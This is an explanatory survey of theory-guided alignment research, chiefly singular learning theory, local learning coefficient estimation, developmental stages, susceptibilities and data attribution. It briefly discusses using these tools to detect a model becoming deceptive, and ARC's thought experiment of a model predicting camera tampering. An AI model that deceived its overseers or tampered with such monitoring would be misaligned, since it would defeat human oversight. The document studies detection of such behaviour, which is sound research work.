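# Mathematical theory applied to trained neural networks in AI alignment: what the hybrid research programs have delivered

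## Background: what it means for theory to guide work on trained networks

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most of the work is empirical: researchers train or modify a model, watch how it behaves, and adjust. A smaller number of researchers work in theory-guided programs, where they start from a mathematical theory of learning, computation or agency, derive a quantity or hypothesis from it, and look for that in neural networks. Five of these programs have a record worth examining: singular learning theory, models of computation in superposition, heuristic explanations, causal incentive analysis and natural latents. Their subjects have little in common, but researchers in all five are betting that mathematics can reveal facts about a network that they would miss, or find too late, by trial and error.

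### Networks and how researchers study them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them or more. Training sets their values. The developer picks a loss, which is a number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, and a computer then changes the parameters in many small steps that bring the loss down (gradient descent). A language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, so its usual loss is

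L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

where w stands for all the parameters together, xᵢ is a stretch of text, yᵢ is the piece that actually came next, and n is the number of examples. If L is a height above every possible setting of w, the resulting surface is the loss landscape, and training is a walk downhill on it.

Parameters stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output, so they change with every input. Each activation belongs to a unit that researchers loosely call a neuron, and neurons are arranged in layers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alternates layers of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, with small feed-forward networks, which process each position separately.

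A checkpoint is a copy of a network's parameters saved partway through training, which lets researchers compare the network at different stages of training. An ablation removes or blanks out one component and measures how much worse the network then performs. Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, gives a typical case: Voita and colleagues (2019) found that removing attention heads specialised in syntax hurt the model more than removing other heads. Course notes from the Bau Lab describe how Nanda and colleagues (2023) combined the two techniques to study a small network learning addition modulo 113. They ablated its memorising circuit and its general-purpose circuit at successive checkpoints, and found that the general-purpose circuit grew before accuracy on unseen sums suddenly jumped.

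Theorists see a chance to contribute because nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network ends up with. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says he can generate mathematics problems from a simple distribution and measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves them, but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He argues that in physics or number theory, researchers nearly always find an explanation for a surprising numerical result of this kind eventually, and that the explanation yields roughly the right number.

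### The prerequisite claim and the guide claim

People who want more theory in alignment hold one of two positions and can easily shift from one to the other in conversation.

The prerequisite claim is that empirical alignment work cannot succeed until the relevant theory exists. Few organisations say this outright. Orthogonal, a European non-profit, comes close with its plan to solve alignment formally, in a way that would scale to superintelligence. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a 2026 announcement, also comes close when it describes chipping away at "the knowledge needed for alignment". Agent foundations is the study of what it means for an idealised agent to have goals, beliefs and trust. But a researcher can work on theory first without believing that everyone else must fail without it.

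The prerequisite claim would gain support if empirical methods hit a limit that more data, compute and effort did not overcome, and a theory then overcame it. It would lose support if an empirical method aligned a system of the kind the claim's defenders had called hopeless without theory. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get because the claim mostly concerns systems more capable than any that exist. Success on current models is weak evidence against it, and failure on them may only mean that developers did a poor job with methods that could have worked. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent. Separately, he thinks it quite possible that they would suffice in principle but that developers would still use them badly. He calls ARC's work the best single backup plan. His view amounts to a conditional version of the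 prerequisite claim, in which a fundamentally new method is necessary in a minority of possible futures and nobody knows yet whether this is one of them.

The guide claim is weaker: theory makes empirical work faster or better aimed, though the work could go on without it. Resolution, founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, makes a version of this claim about automated research. It argues that when AI systems can run experiments in bulk, theory offers a better way to choose which directions to test. Ordinary research can provide evidence for the guide claim if a theory leads researchers to a useful measurement they would not otherwise have made, or if a method derived from the theory works better than the usual one. Evidence against it would be that the theory's quantity closely tracks a familiar one that is easy to measure, or that theorists repeatedly explain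 discoveries only after they have been made.

A program could have an excellent record without supporting the claim that theory is a prerequisite, because showing that a theory helps does not show that other approaches would have failed.

### The five programs

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It reached alignment research through a 2023 summit and the resulting agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Timaeus, a research organisation started in October 2023, has continued the work with Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. The original hope was to detect when a network's internal structure changes during training, so that developers could examine the network at those points, or stop the run if something like deceptiveness was forming.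 By February 2025 Timaeus also had the wider aim of working out how patterns in the training data become structures in the model, and shaping the model by controlling the data.

Research on superposition is spread across several groups. It goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that represent more features (properties of the input) than a layer has dimensions. Later theorists turned from representation to computation, asking how many functions of those features a layer can compute when it has fewer neurons than functions. This matters for alignment because anyone who hopes to detect a plan or deception from a network's activations has to know how densely the network can pack information into them, and in what form.

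Christiano launched the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021 (*Announcing the alignment research center*) and returned to lead it in 2026 after working in government. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem it set out to solve with a thought experiment, in which a model predicts what the cameras around a vault will see. We would like to tell when the model predicts that the diamond inside will stay put and when it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras, but the predicted images are the same in both cases. ARC tries to find a heuristic explanation, which is an account of why the network behaves as it does that gives numerical estimates but is not a proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one ARC researcher, describes the intended use, which is to estimate from a model's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, even if no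 such failure has appeared in a sample, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

According to Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, causal incentive analysis began with conversations that he and Tom Everitt had in 2019 about Judea Pearl's causal models. Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Everitt, then at DeepMind, founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, as FHI reported at the time. The group draws an agent and its surroundings as a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, and uses the graph to work out what the agent would benefit from knowing or controlling. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, stress that this approach is practical because incentives shape behaviour and can be studied without fully understanding the system's internal workings. The longer-term aim, set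 out by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues in *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, is a theory of agency that would also help people recognise agents, measure agency and predict how agents generalise.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell, who developed the concept, consider two agents that have learned about the same environment and make the same predictions, but may use different internal variables to make them. They ask when one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's. In alignment, the two agents are a human and an AI. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that the inputs to human values are things in the human's own model of the world rather than microscopic physical states, so an AI that is to serve those values needs some way to connect its concepts to ours.

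### Four tests

The same four tests apply to each program.

1. Measurable in trained networks: someone can estimate the theory's quantity in a network that came out of ordinary training, and repeated estimates agree.
2. Predicted in advance: the theorists committed themselves to a result before anyone had measured it.
3. Better than a baseline: the method beats a simpler or standard one that does the same task without the theory, at comparable cost.
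4. Used in practice: people who train or check models do something differently because of it.

A program can pass the first and fail the third. Suppose a theory assigns each passage in the training data a "grip", defined by the shape of the loss landscape, and implies that the network has memorised the high-grip passages word for word. A team finds that grip is measurable in a trained transformer, since repeated runs agree to within two percent and the estimator gives the right answer in tiny networks where the value can be worked out by hand. The team then hides 1,000 passages in the training data and uses grip to recover 800 of them in 200 hours of computing. A colleague sorts all the passages by loss, lowest first, and recovers 850 in two hours. The theory may well be true, and grip may be a real property of the network, but there is no reason to use it to find memorised text.

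That verdict depends on a fair comparison. Both methods have to do the same task. If the colleague had searched for passages that occur many times in the data, which are probably easier to find, comparing 850 with 800 would mean nothing. The methods also have to use comparable compute. If grip had won with a hundred times as much, a reader could not tell whether the theory or the extra compute was responsible, since the rival could have used the same compute to average over many checkpoints. Finally, someone has to tune the competing method. Researchers spend months tuning their own method and perhaps an afternoon on the other one, so theirs can easily win because of the extra tuning without their noticing.

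Whether a method appears to succeed can depend entirely on the baseline it is compared with. ARC reports in its research overview that its method for studying rare outputs of small language models did better than naive sampling but no better than methods that search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. Sampling is a weak baseline here because if a behaviour occurs once in a million runs, ten thousand runs will contain 0.01 instances of it on average, and the estimate will almost always be zero. ARC has since adopted the goal of building an estimator that works from the weights and at least matches random sampling. It is useful to set the baseline in advance, although this one remains weak for rare events.

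A comparison can also be unfair to the theory. Standard methods have often had years of refinement, and a young theory that loses to them may still improve. The loss is good evidence about what a developer should use today, but much weaker evidence about how well the theory will eventually do.

### Naming failure in advance

Predictions count for more when the people making them also say what would show them to be wrong, as *Towards Developmental Interpretability* did in July 2023. The agenda relied on phase transitions, which are sudden shifts between qualitatively different configurations of a network, and it listed four ways this approach could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually, or so nearly constant that looking at them simplifies nothing. They might also be too large, each involving most of the model, or too isolated from one another to add up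 to an understanding of the whole. The researchers allowed six months for sanity checks, after which they expected to know whether the idea was worth pursuing.

Timaeus published its first progress update in February 2024, close to schedule. It restated its doubts as two questions. The first was whether researchers could estimate the central quantities of singular learning theory at sufficient scale, and whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models. This question covers the measurement test and the prediction test almost exactly. The second was whether structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions. Timaeus judged that four months of work had significantly reduced both uncertainties.

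This is more than most research programs offer, but it has gaps. The list of failures contains no numbers, so "too infrequent" has no threshold. When Timaeus concluded that enough important structure forms in discrete stages, it was also deciding how much was enough. It also changed its central term. The transitions it had found were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps, and it began to call them "developmental stages". That may be the right response to the data, but it makes the original hypothesis harder to refute. Neither document mentions that a simpler method might find the same stages just as well, which could happen even if the program avoided all four listed failures.

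In its report on 2024, Timaeus wrote that correct predictions about toy models are not enough for the research to make a difference. It gave itself 6 to 12 months from February 2025 to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in the frontier models of that time.

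## Singular learning theory: measuring how constrained a trained network is

Training data only partly determine a network's parameters. For example, a toy network with one hidden neuron might multiply its input x by a and then by b, so that the output is abx. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 give the same function, and if b = 0, the output is zero whatever a is. Real networks have many such redundancies, and singular learning theory measures how much freedom they leave in the parameters.

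*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for a statistical model to be regular. Different parameter settings must give different predictions, and the Fisher information must be positive definite everywhere, meaning that a small parameter change in any direction changes the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. A model that fails either condition is singular. The toy network fails both because changing a and b while keeping ab constant doesn't change its predictions.

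Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that AIC and BIC, two standard formulas for choosing between models, do not directly apply to singular ones. BIC adds a fixed penalty for each parameter, which makes little sense if many combinations of parameters have no effect.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Watanabe replaced the parameter count with a different number. Start from a trained solution w* at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks according to

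V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases, and λ is the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues call it the local learning coefficient (LLC) when it describes the neighbourhood of one particular solution. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings do almost as well as w*.

Three small cases show how it works.

- If the loss is u², it stays below ε as long as u is between −√ε and √ε. The length of that interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With d independent parameters like this one, λ = d/2, which is the value for any regular model.
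- If the loss is (u + v)², the good settings form a strip around the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length does not depend on ε, so λ = 1/2 again, even though there are now two parameters. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.
- If the loss is u⁴, u can range up to ε^(1/4) on either side, so λ = 1/4. The valley is flatter at the bottom than a parabola, and u counts for half as much.

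A parameter that has no effect adds nothing to λ, so λ is roughly half the number of directions that the data constrain. Directions in which the loss rises slowly count for less. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time we halve an already small error.

The coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. If we measure u in units ten times smaller, the curvature of u² changes by a factor of 100, but the exponent is still 1/2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) points out that ordinary measures of a solution's flatness lack this property because they rely on curvature. Exact values of the coefficient are hard to get, and mathematicians have them only for deep linear networks and a few other special cases. Kurumadani adds an upper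 bound for networks with a single hidden layer, but researchers have to estimate the coefficient for transformers.

### When a Bayesian learner changes its mind

The theory's best-known prediction concerns a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution (the posterior) over all parameter settings and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Suppose we add up the weight in the neighbourhood of one solution and take the negative logarithm. The result is the free energy of that solution, and Watanabe showed that for n examples it is approximately

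F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's loss. The learner puts most of its probability where F is lowest. For a regular model λ = d/2 and the formula reduces to BIC.

Suppose one solution has λ = 20, and a more complex one has λ = 50 but fits better by 0.01 per example. The better fit favors the complex solution by 0.01n, while its extra complexity counts against it by 30 log n.

| Examples (n) | Value of better fit, 0.01n | Cost of complexity, 30 log n | Preferred solution |
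|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | simpler |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | about even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | more complex |

The switch to the complex solution is sudden. Near n = 31,000, another thousand examples add about 9 to the natural log of the odds in its favour, which multiplies the odds by roughly 8,000. The exact switching point is less certain, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If those terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the switch would move by about 1,100 examples.

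Watanabe also showed that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner's expected excess error on new examples is about λ/n. Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that this doesn't explain why neural networks generalise so well. A low λ means that many parameter settings give nearly the same function, but it doesn't explain why functions of that kind should be the ones that fit the real world. For example, someone could design a network in which a useless lookup table takes up an enormous volume of parameter space, and a Bayesian learner with little data would favour the table.

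Skalse's objection seems right about explaining generalisation. A defender can reply that λ depends on the data as well as the architecture, as Lau and colleagues note, and that with enough data the nL term would eliminate the lookup table, but networks generalise with much less data than that. The objection does not undermine the LLC as a measurement of trained networks, which is the use that matters most for alignment.

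Bayesian learning also differs from actual training. The Bayesian learner switches at 31,000 as it receives more data, whereas gradient descent moves a single parameter setting across the loss landscape, often with a fixed dataset. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) accept that the general connection between the two "remains to be understood" and treat it as an analogy.

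Two findings make the analogy more plausible. Mandt and colleagues (2017), cited by Cullen and colleagues, found that gradient descent with noise and a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior. In small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it), Chen and colleagues (2023) found that Bayesian inference and gradient descent both switch rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and that the estimated LLC changes suddenly when they do. This is a decent reason to look for LLC changes during training, but no reason to think that the free energy formula can predict the training step at which a change will occur. Cullen and colleagues explicitly refuse to equate n with training time.

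### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues get around this in several steps.

1. They rearrange the free energy formula to get λ ≈ (F − nL)/log n. This is correct in principle but useless in practice, since F is an integral over a region with millions of dimensions.
2. They replace the sharp boundary of that region with a penalty, (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², which acts like a spring pulling the parameters back towards w*. A larger γ means a stiffer spring.
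3. They replace F with an average. Watanabe had shown that the average of nL over draws from a suitably softened posterior matches F in its leading terms. To soften the posterior, one multiplies the loss in it by β = 1/log n, so that the draws roam further from the minimum. The estimate becomes nβ times the difference between the average loss of the draws and the loss at w*.
4. They make the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters a little way down the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. One step costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.
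5. They discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.

For example, with 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the trained network has a loss of 2.000 and the draws average 2.046, the estimated LLC is about 50.

An average loss can count directions because their steepness cancels out. In a single direction where the loss rises as μu²/2, a larger steepness μ makes the loss rise faster but also keeps the draws closer to the bottom. The two effects cancel exactly, so the average rise is 1/(2nβ) whatever μ is, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for u⁴ gives 1/4, so the estimator agrees with the small cases above.

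The spring spoils this cancellation. With it, the direction contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

which is close to 1/2 only if the loss is much stiffer than the spring. If the spring is stiffer, the contribution is about nβμ/(2γ), which is proportional to the steepness. The estimator then adds up curvature instead of counting directions. But a weak spring has its own problem, because the draws may wander into a different valley. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the compromise: γ should let the sampler cover the whole minimum without including its neighbours. A rival measure of basin volume, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), avoids the spring and needs only a small number of samples, whereas SGLD can take many passes through the data to settle down.

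Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear in between. The true LLC is known for these networks, and the estimates were accurate in tests with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Settings known to favour simpler solutions gave a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. In these networks, then, the LLC contains information that the training loss does not. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise credits the LLC with distinguishing models that have similar training losses.

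### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints during the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to predict the next output of a hidden linear rule from a series of examples. They smoothed each LLC curve and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling. They used the plateaus as boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and structure that coincided with each stage.

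The language model had five stages. In the first, it learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer sequences and began to use position. Attention heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third stage. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again, formed in the fourth. The regression network first learned the best guess it could make without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kind of problem it was trained on. Other random seeds gave similar stages.

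This is good evidence that the LLC tracks something real, but the theory did not predict which abilities would appear in each stage. It only gave researchers a reason to look for stages. Researchers had already found induction heads in transformers of this design, which Hoogland and colleagues adopted so that they could compare results. Anyone who knew about induction heads could have followed their formation directly. The LLC would be more valuable if it could find a change that nobody had thought to look for, but this experiment could not test that.

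Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with a baseline in the regression network, using standard statistics of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). These statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC showed. Their explanation is that flat directions add nothing to the Hessian's trace, while its rank counts a u⁴ direction as completely flat. The result supports the theory, but it comes from one tiny network.

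*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (George Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines the LLC by varying the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, while holding the others fixed. Kurumadani describes how George Wang's team used this refined LLC to follow attention heads as the heads took on different roles during training. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), the refined LLC separated the roles of heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already understood.

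A component's coefficient cannot be read as its share of the total. In the (u + v)² example, u has a coefficient of 1/2 if v is fixed, v has 1/2 if u is fixed, and the pair together also has 1/2. Ji and colleagues give a different kind of example. The loss (y + x²)² has a coefficient of 1/2, but holding y at zero leaves only x⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4.

### Grokking and a simpler competitor

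Grokking is the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples that networks can show long after they have fitted their training data, as in the modular addition network described earlier. Cullen and colleagues interpret it as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC. They studied a two-layer network that adds numbers modulo p using K hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. For this network they derived a formula for the LLC of a typical generalising solution:

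λ = K(3p − 1)/2

They then trained networks with various values of p and K, and the final estimated LLC grew linearly with both, as the formula implies.

The program needs advance predictions, but this one is not demanding, because a researcher could have predicted almost the same lines without singular learning theory by using half the parameter count. The network has 3pK parameters, so half the count is 3pK/2, which also grows linearly with p and K. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and half the parameter count is 81,408.

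The formulas also do not straightforwardly put the two solutions in the expected order. For memorisation, Cullen and colleagues derive a value between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, which in the same example is between about 2,800 and 27,100. That is lower than the value for generalisation, whereas the grokking account predicts that it should be higher. The two values are not fully comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained solution may use fewer effective neurons than K, which would lower its coefficient. Still, the evidence that the LLC falls has to come from the experiments.

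In experiments by Cullen and colleagues across 100 random seeds, the local learning coefficient (LLC) rose to a peak and then declined, while training accuracy stayed near its maximum and validation accuracy climbed. They estimated the LLC from training data alone, so a developer could in principle use it to detect generalisation without a test set.

But Cullen and colleagues also plotted the trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of curvature, and it followed the LLC closely until the end of the transition. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise. They think the network was becoming simpler overall but steeper in the directions that still mattered. That may be right, in which case the LLC captures something that curvature alone does not. For detecting grokking, though, the simpler measure worked about as well.

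### Pythia-1B: comparing the LLC with a known circuit

Pythia is a family of open language models with checkpoints available from throughout training. Ji and colleagues report that Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the LLC to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and that others have used it or the related method of susceptibilities on a reward model with 9 billion. The LLC can therefore be estimated for fairly large models, but Ji and colleagues argue that its meaning at that scale was still unclear. Researchers had not compared it with an independently identified mechanism, checked how far the sampled parameters strayed, or separated the LLC from the Fisher information. Ji and colleagues set out to do all three on Pythia-1B.

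The task was bracket matching, in which the model is given a string such as ( [ ] and has to close the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Pythia-1B is mediocre at this. With four types of bracket, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5 percent of the scored positions. In most of its errors, it opens another bracket, which is often legal.

Ji and colleagues first found the circuit by standard interpretability methods, without using any geometry. They ablated each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward networks) and traced how information passed between them. They assigned roles to 26 components, which encode the tokens, record the open brackets, read off the type needed, convert it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. As a check, they deleted the directions in the activations that carried the record of open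 brackets, and accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, sampling only from a region where the model's predictions hardly changed.

At the final checkpoint, the estimated LLC and ablation ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But the estimated LLC's rank correlation with the trace of the Fisher information, which just adds up the steepness of the loss in every direction, was 0.997. The formula for the spring explains why. At the paper's settings, the spring was stiffer than the loss in most directions, so the estimator was adding up curvature.

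The 0.64 correlation is fragile. It fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. When they changed the scale on which they perturbed the parameters, the two correlations became 0.86 and 0.56. The estimate clearly depends on the choice of coordinates, although the theoretical LLC does not.

Ji and colleagues used the full spectrum of the Fisher information to calculate whether a weaker spring (a smaller γ) or a larger nβ would recover the true count. The estimate began to count directions, but it never settled on a value, although in theory it should level off at λ. Each tenfold increase in the ratio of nβ to γ multiplied the estimate by about four or more, as weaker directions came into range. Pythia-1B had no gap between the directions that mattered and those that did not, so over the range they examined, the count depended on where they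 chose to stop.

Terms beyond the Fisher information, which would reveal features like a u⁴ valley, typically made up 0.032 percent of the estimate in the most demanding setting sampled. Counting directions in this way is also older than the LLC estimator, since the formula gives half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

For alignment, the more interesting question is whether geometry shows when a mechanism forms. Ji and colleagues measured how three geometric quantities changed between adjacent checkpoints, and compared this with how the effect of ablating a component changed. The gain Fisher measures how steeply predictions change when one scales a component's output. The table gives median partial rank correlations, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

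| Quantity | With the component's own ablation effect | With the typical component's ablation effect | Own effect, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Count of constrained directions (LLC estimate at large nβ) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The Fisher trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares, since it predicts the typical component almost as well as it predicts the right one. The count is more specific to each component, but it fails for the 26 components in the circuit, which a researcher would most want to follow.

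That failure has a good theoretical explanation. Suppose a component's output is sθ plus noise, with s fixed and θ trained. Its learning coefficient is 1/2 for every value of s, because the data constrain one direction, but the effect of removing the component is proportional to s². The circuit components became more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, which a count of directions does not measure.

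The gain Fisher did far better than the other two, and it requires no singular learning theory. Its success is partly to be expected, though, because scaling an output down slightly is very close to a small ablation.

The geometry added something beyond the Fisher information in one respect. For 43 pairs of components in the circuit, Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the response to the other. After they controlled for the Fisher information, this measure still correlated weakly with the extra effect of ablating both components together. The correlation replicated on three fresh sets of inputs, at 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

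Ji and colleagues also tested the standard SGLD sampler with the reference software's settings. They ran 48 chains on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints, and none ended in the region where predictions are preserved. With the smaller of two step sizes, the weights typically moved by about three times their own magnitude. The estimated LLC was negative in nearly every condition, which a true LLC cannot be. This was partly because Pythia learned from general text, so its parameters do not minimise the loss on bracket strings and the sampler could find parameters with lower loss. When the spring was stiff enough to keep the chains in the region, with γ around 700,000, the draws reflected only the spring and not the loss.

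The sampler's output did contain some signal, however. In an earlier sweep with an even weaker spring, it tracked how well the model represented the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after controls. None of the local measurements did this. But the correlation between changes at adjacent checkpoints was only 0.02, so the output followed a slow trend and could not show when the change happened. For the full model, the output also had a correlation of about −0.99 with the ordinary loss during training, so plotting the loss would have given nearly the same information, although the relationship was considerably looser after step 2,000.

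These results come from one model and one synthetic task, and they do not overturn the work on small transformers. Hoogland and colleagues used networks hundreds of times smaller, studied the losses those networks had trained on, and reported stable estimates when the term pulling draws back toward the trained weights was strong enough. But an LLC curve from a large model is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how far the draws moved from the trained weights and what estimate the Fisher information alone would have given.

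## Singular learning theory: tracing and changing what data does to a network

Developers cannot directly adjust the LLC, which measures how tightly the data constrain a trained network, but they can adjust the data. Since 2025, researchers at Timaeus have used the same mathematics to estimate how a network would respond if its training data contained more of a particular kind of text, and then to choose data that should produce the response they want.

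### Measuring the response to a change in data

Suppose q is the distribution of the training data and q′ is something we might add, such as Python code or a single sentence. The mixture

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

contains a share h of the new material. Next we pick an observable φ, which is any number that depends on the network's parameters, such as its loss on some test questions. We write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ over a Bayesian posterior formed with the mixture. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes when we begin to add q′:

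χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

Here nβ sets how sharply the posterior concentrates on low-loss parameters, as in the LLC estimator. *Patterning in Practice*, the work of Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), recalls a standard identity from statistical physics that lets researchers estimate χ without retraining anything:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q, and the covariance is over draws from the posterior for the original data. Adding q′ multiplies the weight of each draw by exp(−nβhΔL), so draws with a higher loss on q′ than on q lose weight. If φ tends to be higher in those draws, its average falls.

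For example, suppose four equally likely draws have ΔL values of 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and φ values of 2.3, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7. The covariance is 0.02, so χ = −0.02. With nβ = 300 and h = 0.01, the average of φ should fall by 300 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.06, from 2.00 to 1.94. Reweighting the four draws exactly gives 1.942. With h = 0.1, the formula gives 1.40, which is lower than φ in any of the draws, while the exact answer is 1.80. So a susceptibility accurately predicts the effect of only small changes in the data.

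Researchers draw the parameters with SGLD, as they do for the LLC, and record φ and the loss on every passage at each draw, so one round of sampling is enough to estimate the susceptibility to every passage. The sampler's problems, including its dependence on the spring, also affect these estimates. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same definition outside language and takes the derivative at mixtures other than the original one as well.

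### Grouping tokens by how the network responds

We can see which part of a network responds by letting φ be the rise in loss when only one attention head's parameters vary and the rest stay fixed. Each token in its context then has a list of susceptibilities, one for each head.

Baker and colleagues introduced this method in *Structural Inference* (2025) and applied it to the 3-million-parameter transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. They looked for the directions in which the 16-number lists varied most. The second largest linked tokens that complete a repeated sequence with the induction heads that predict them and the earlier heads that feed those heads. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet add that this direction reflects a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, since other heads suppress the continuation that the circuit promotes.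 The direction also separates the heads less cleanly if each head's values aren't rescaled first.

The method thus passed a test on a known circuit. It also linked that circuit to the text the circuit responds to, which an LLC curve cannot do.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for structure that nobody had specified beforehand. They computed Pythia-14M's susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, joined each token to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and searched for groups with many internal links and few external ones. They found 510 interpretable clusters. One contains words that start sentences, another the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another the commas in lists of email addresses. Full stops that end sentences and those used as decimal points fall into different clusters, although the token is the same.

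Their theory gives a reason to expect clusters. It breaks the statistics of text into patterns, or modes, each linking a kind of context with a kind of continuation. A token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. Calculating the modes would require the true probability of every continuation of every context, which nobody has, so the theory didn't predict which clusters Gordon and colleagues would find.

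Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe another network's activations using a small number of directions at a time. Half of the clusters had a matching feature. This is decent evidence that the clusters are real, because the two methods work very differently, but the autoencoders came from Pythia-70M, a larger model than the one used to find the clusters. A cluster with no match could be something that autoencoders miss, a difference between the two models, or noise. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are unlikely to be quirks of one small network.

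### Bayesian influence functions against EK-FAC

If φ is the loss on one test example and q′ is a single training example, a susceptibility answers an old question in statistics: how much did this training example affect that prediction? The classical answer is the influence function

−∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

where ∇φ and ∇ℓ are the gradients of the test loss and the training example's loss, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. In a singular model H has no inverse, because some directions have no curvature. It is also far too large to compute for a big network. EK-FAC, the standard approximation, treats each layer separately and breaks its part of the matrix into smaller factors, which are cheap to invert. It needs an expensive fitting phase first.

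*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with the Bayesian influence function (BIF), −Cov(ℓ, φ), estimated from SGLD draws. The BIF requires no inverse Hessian and works for any type of layer, whereas EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers.

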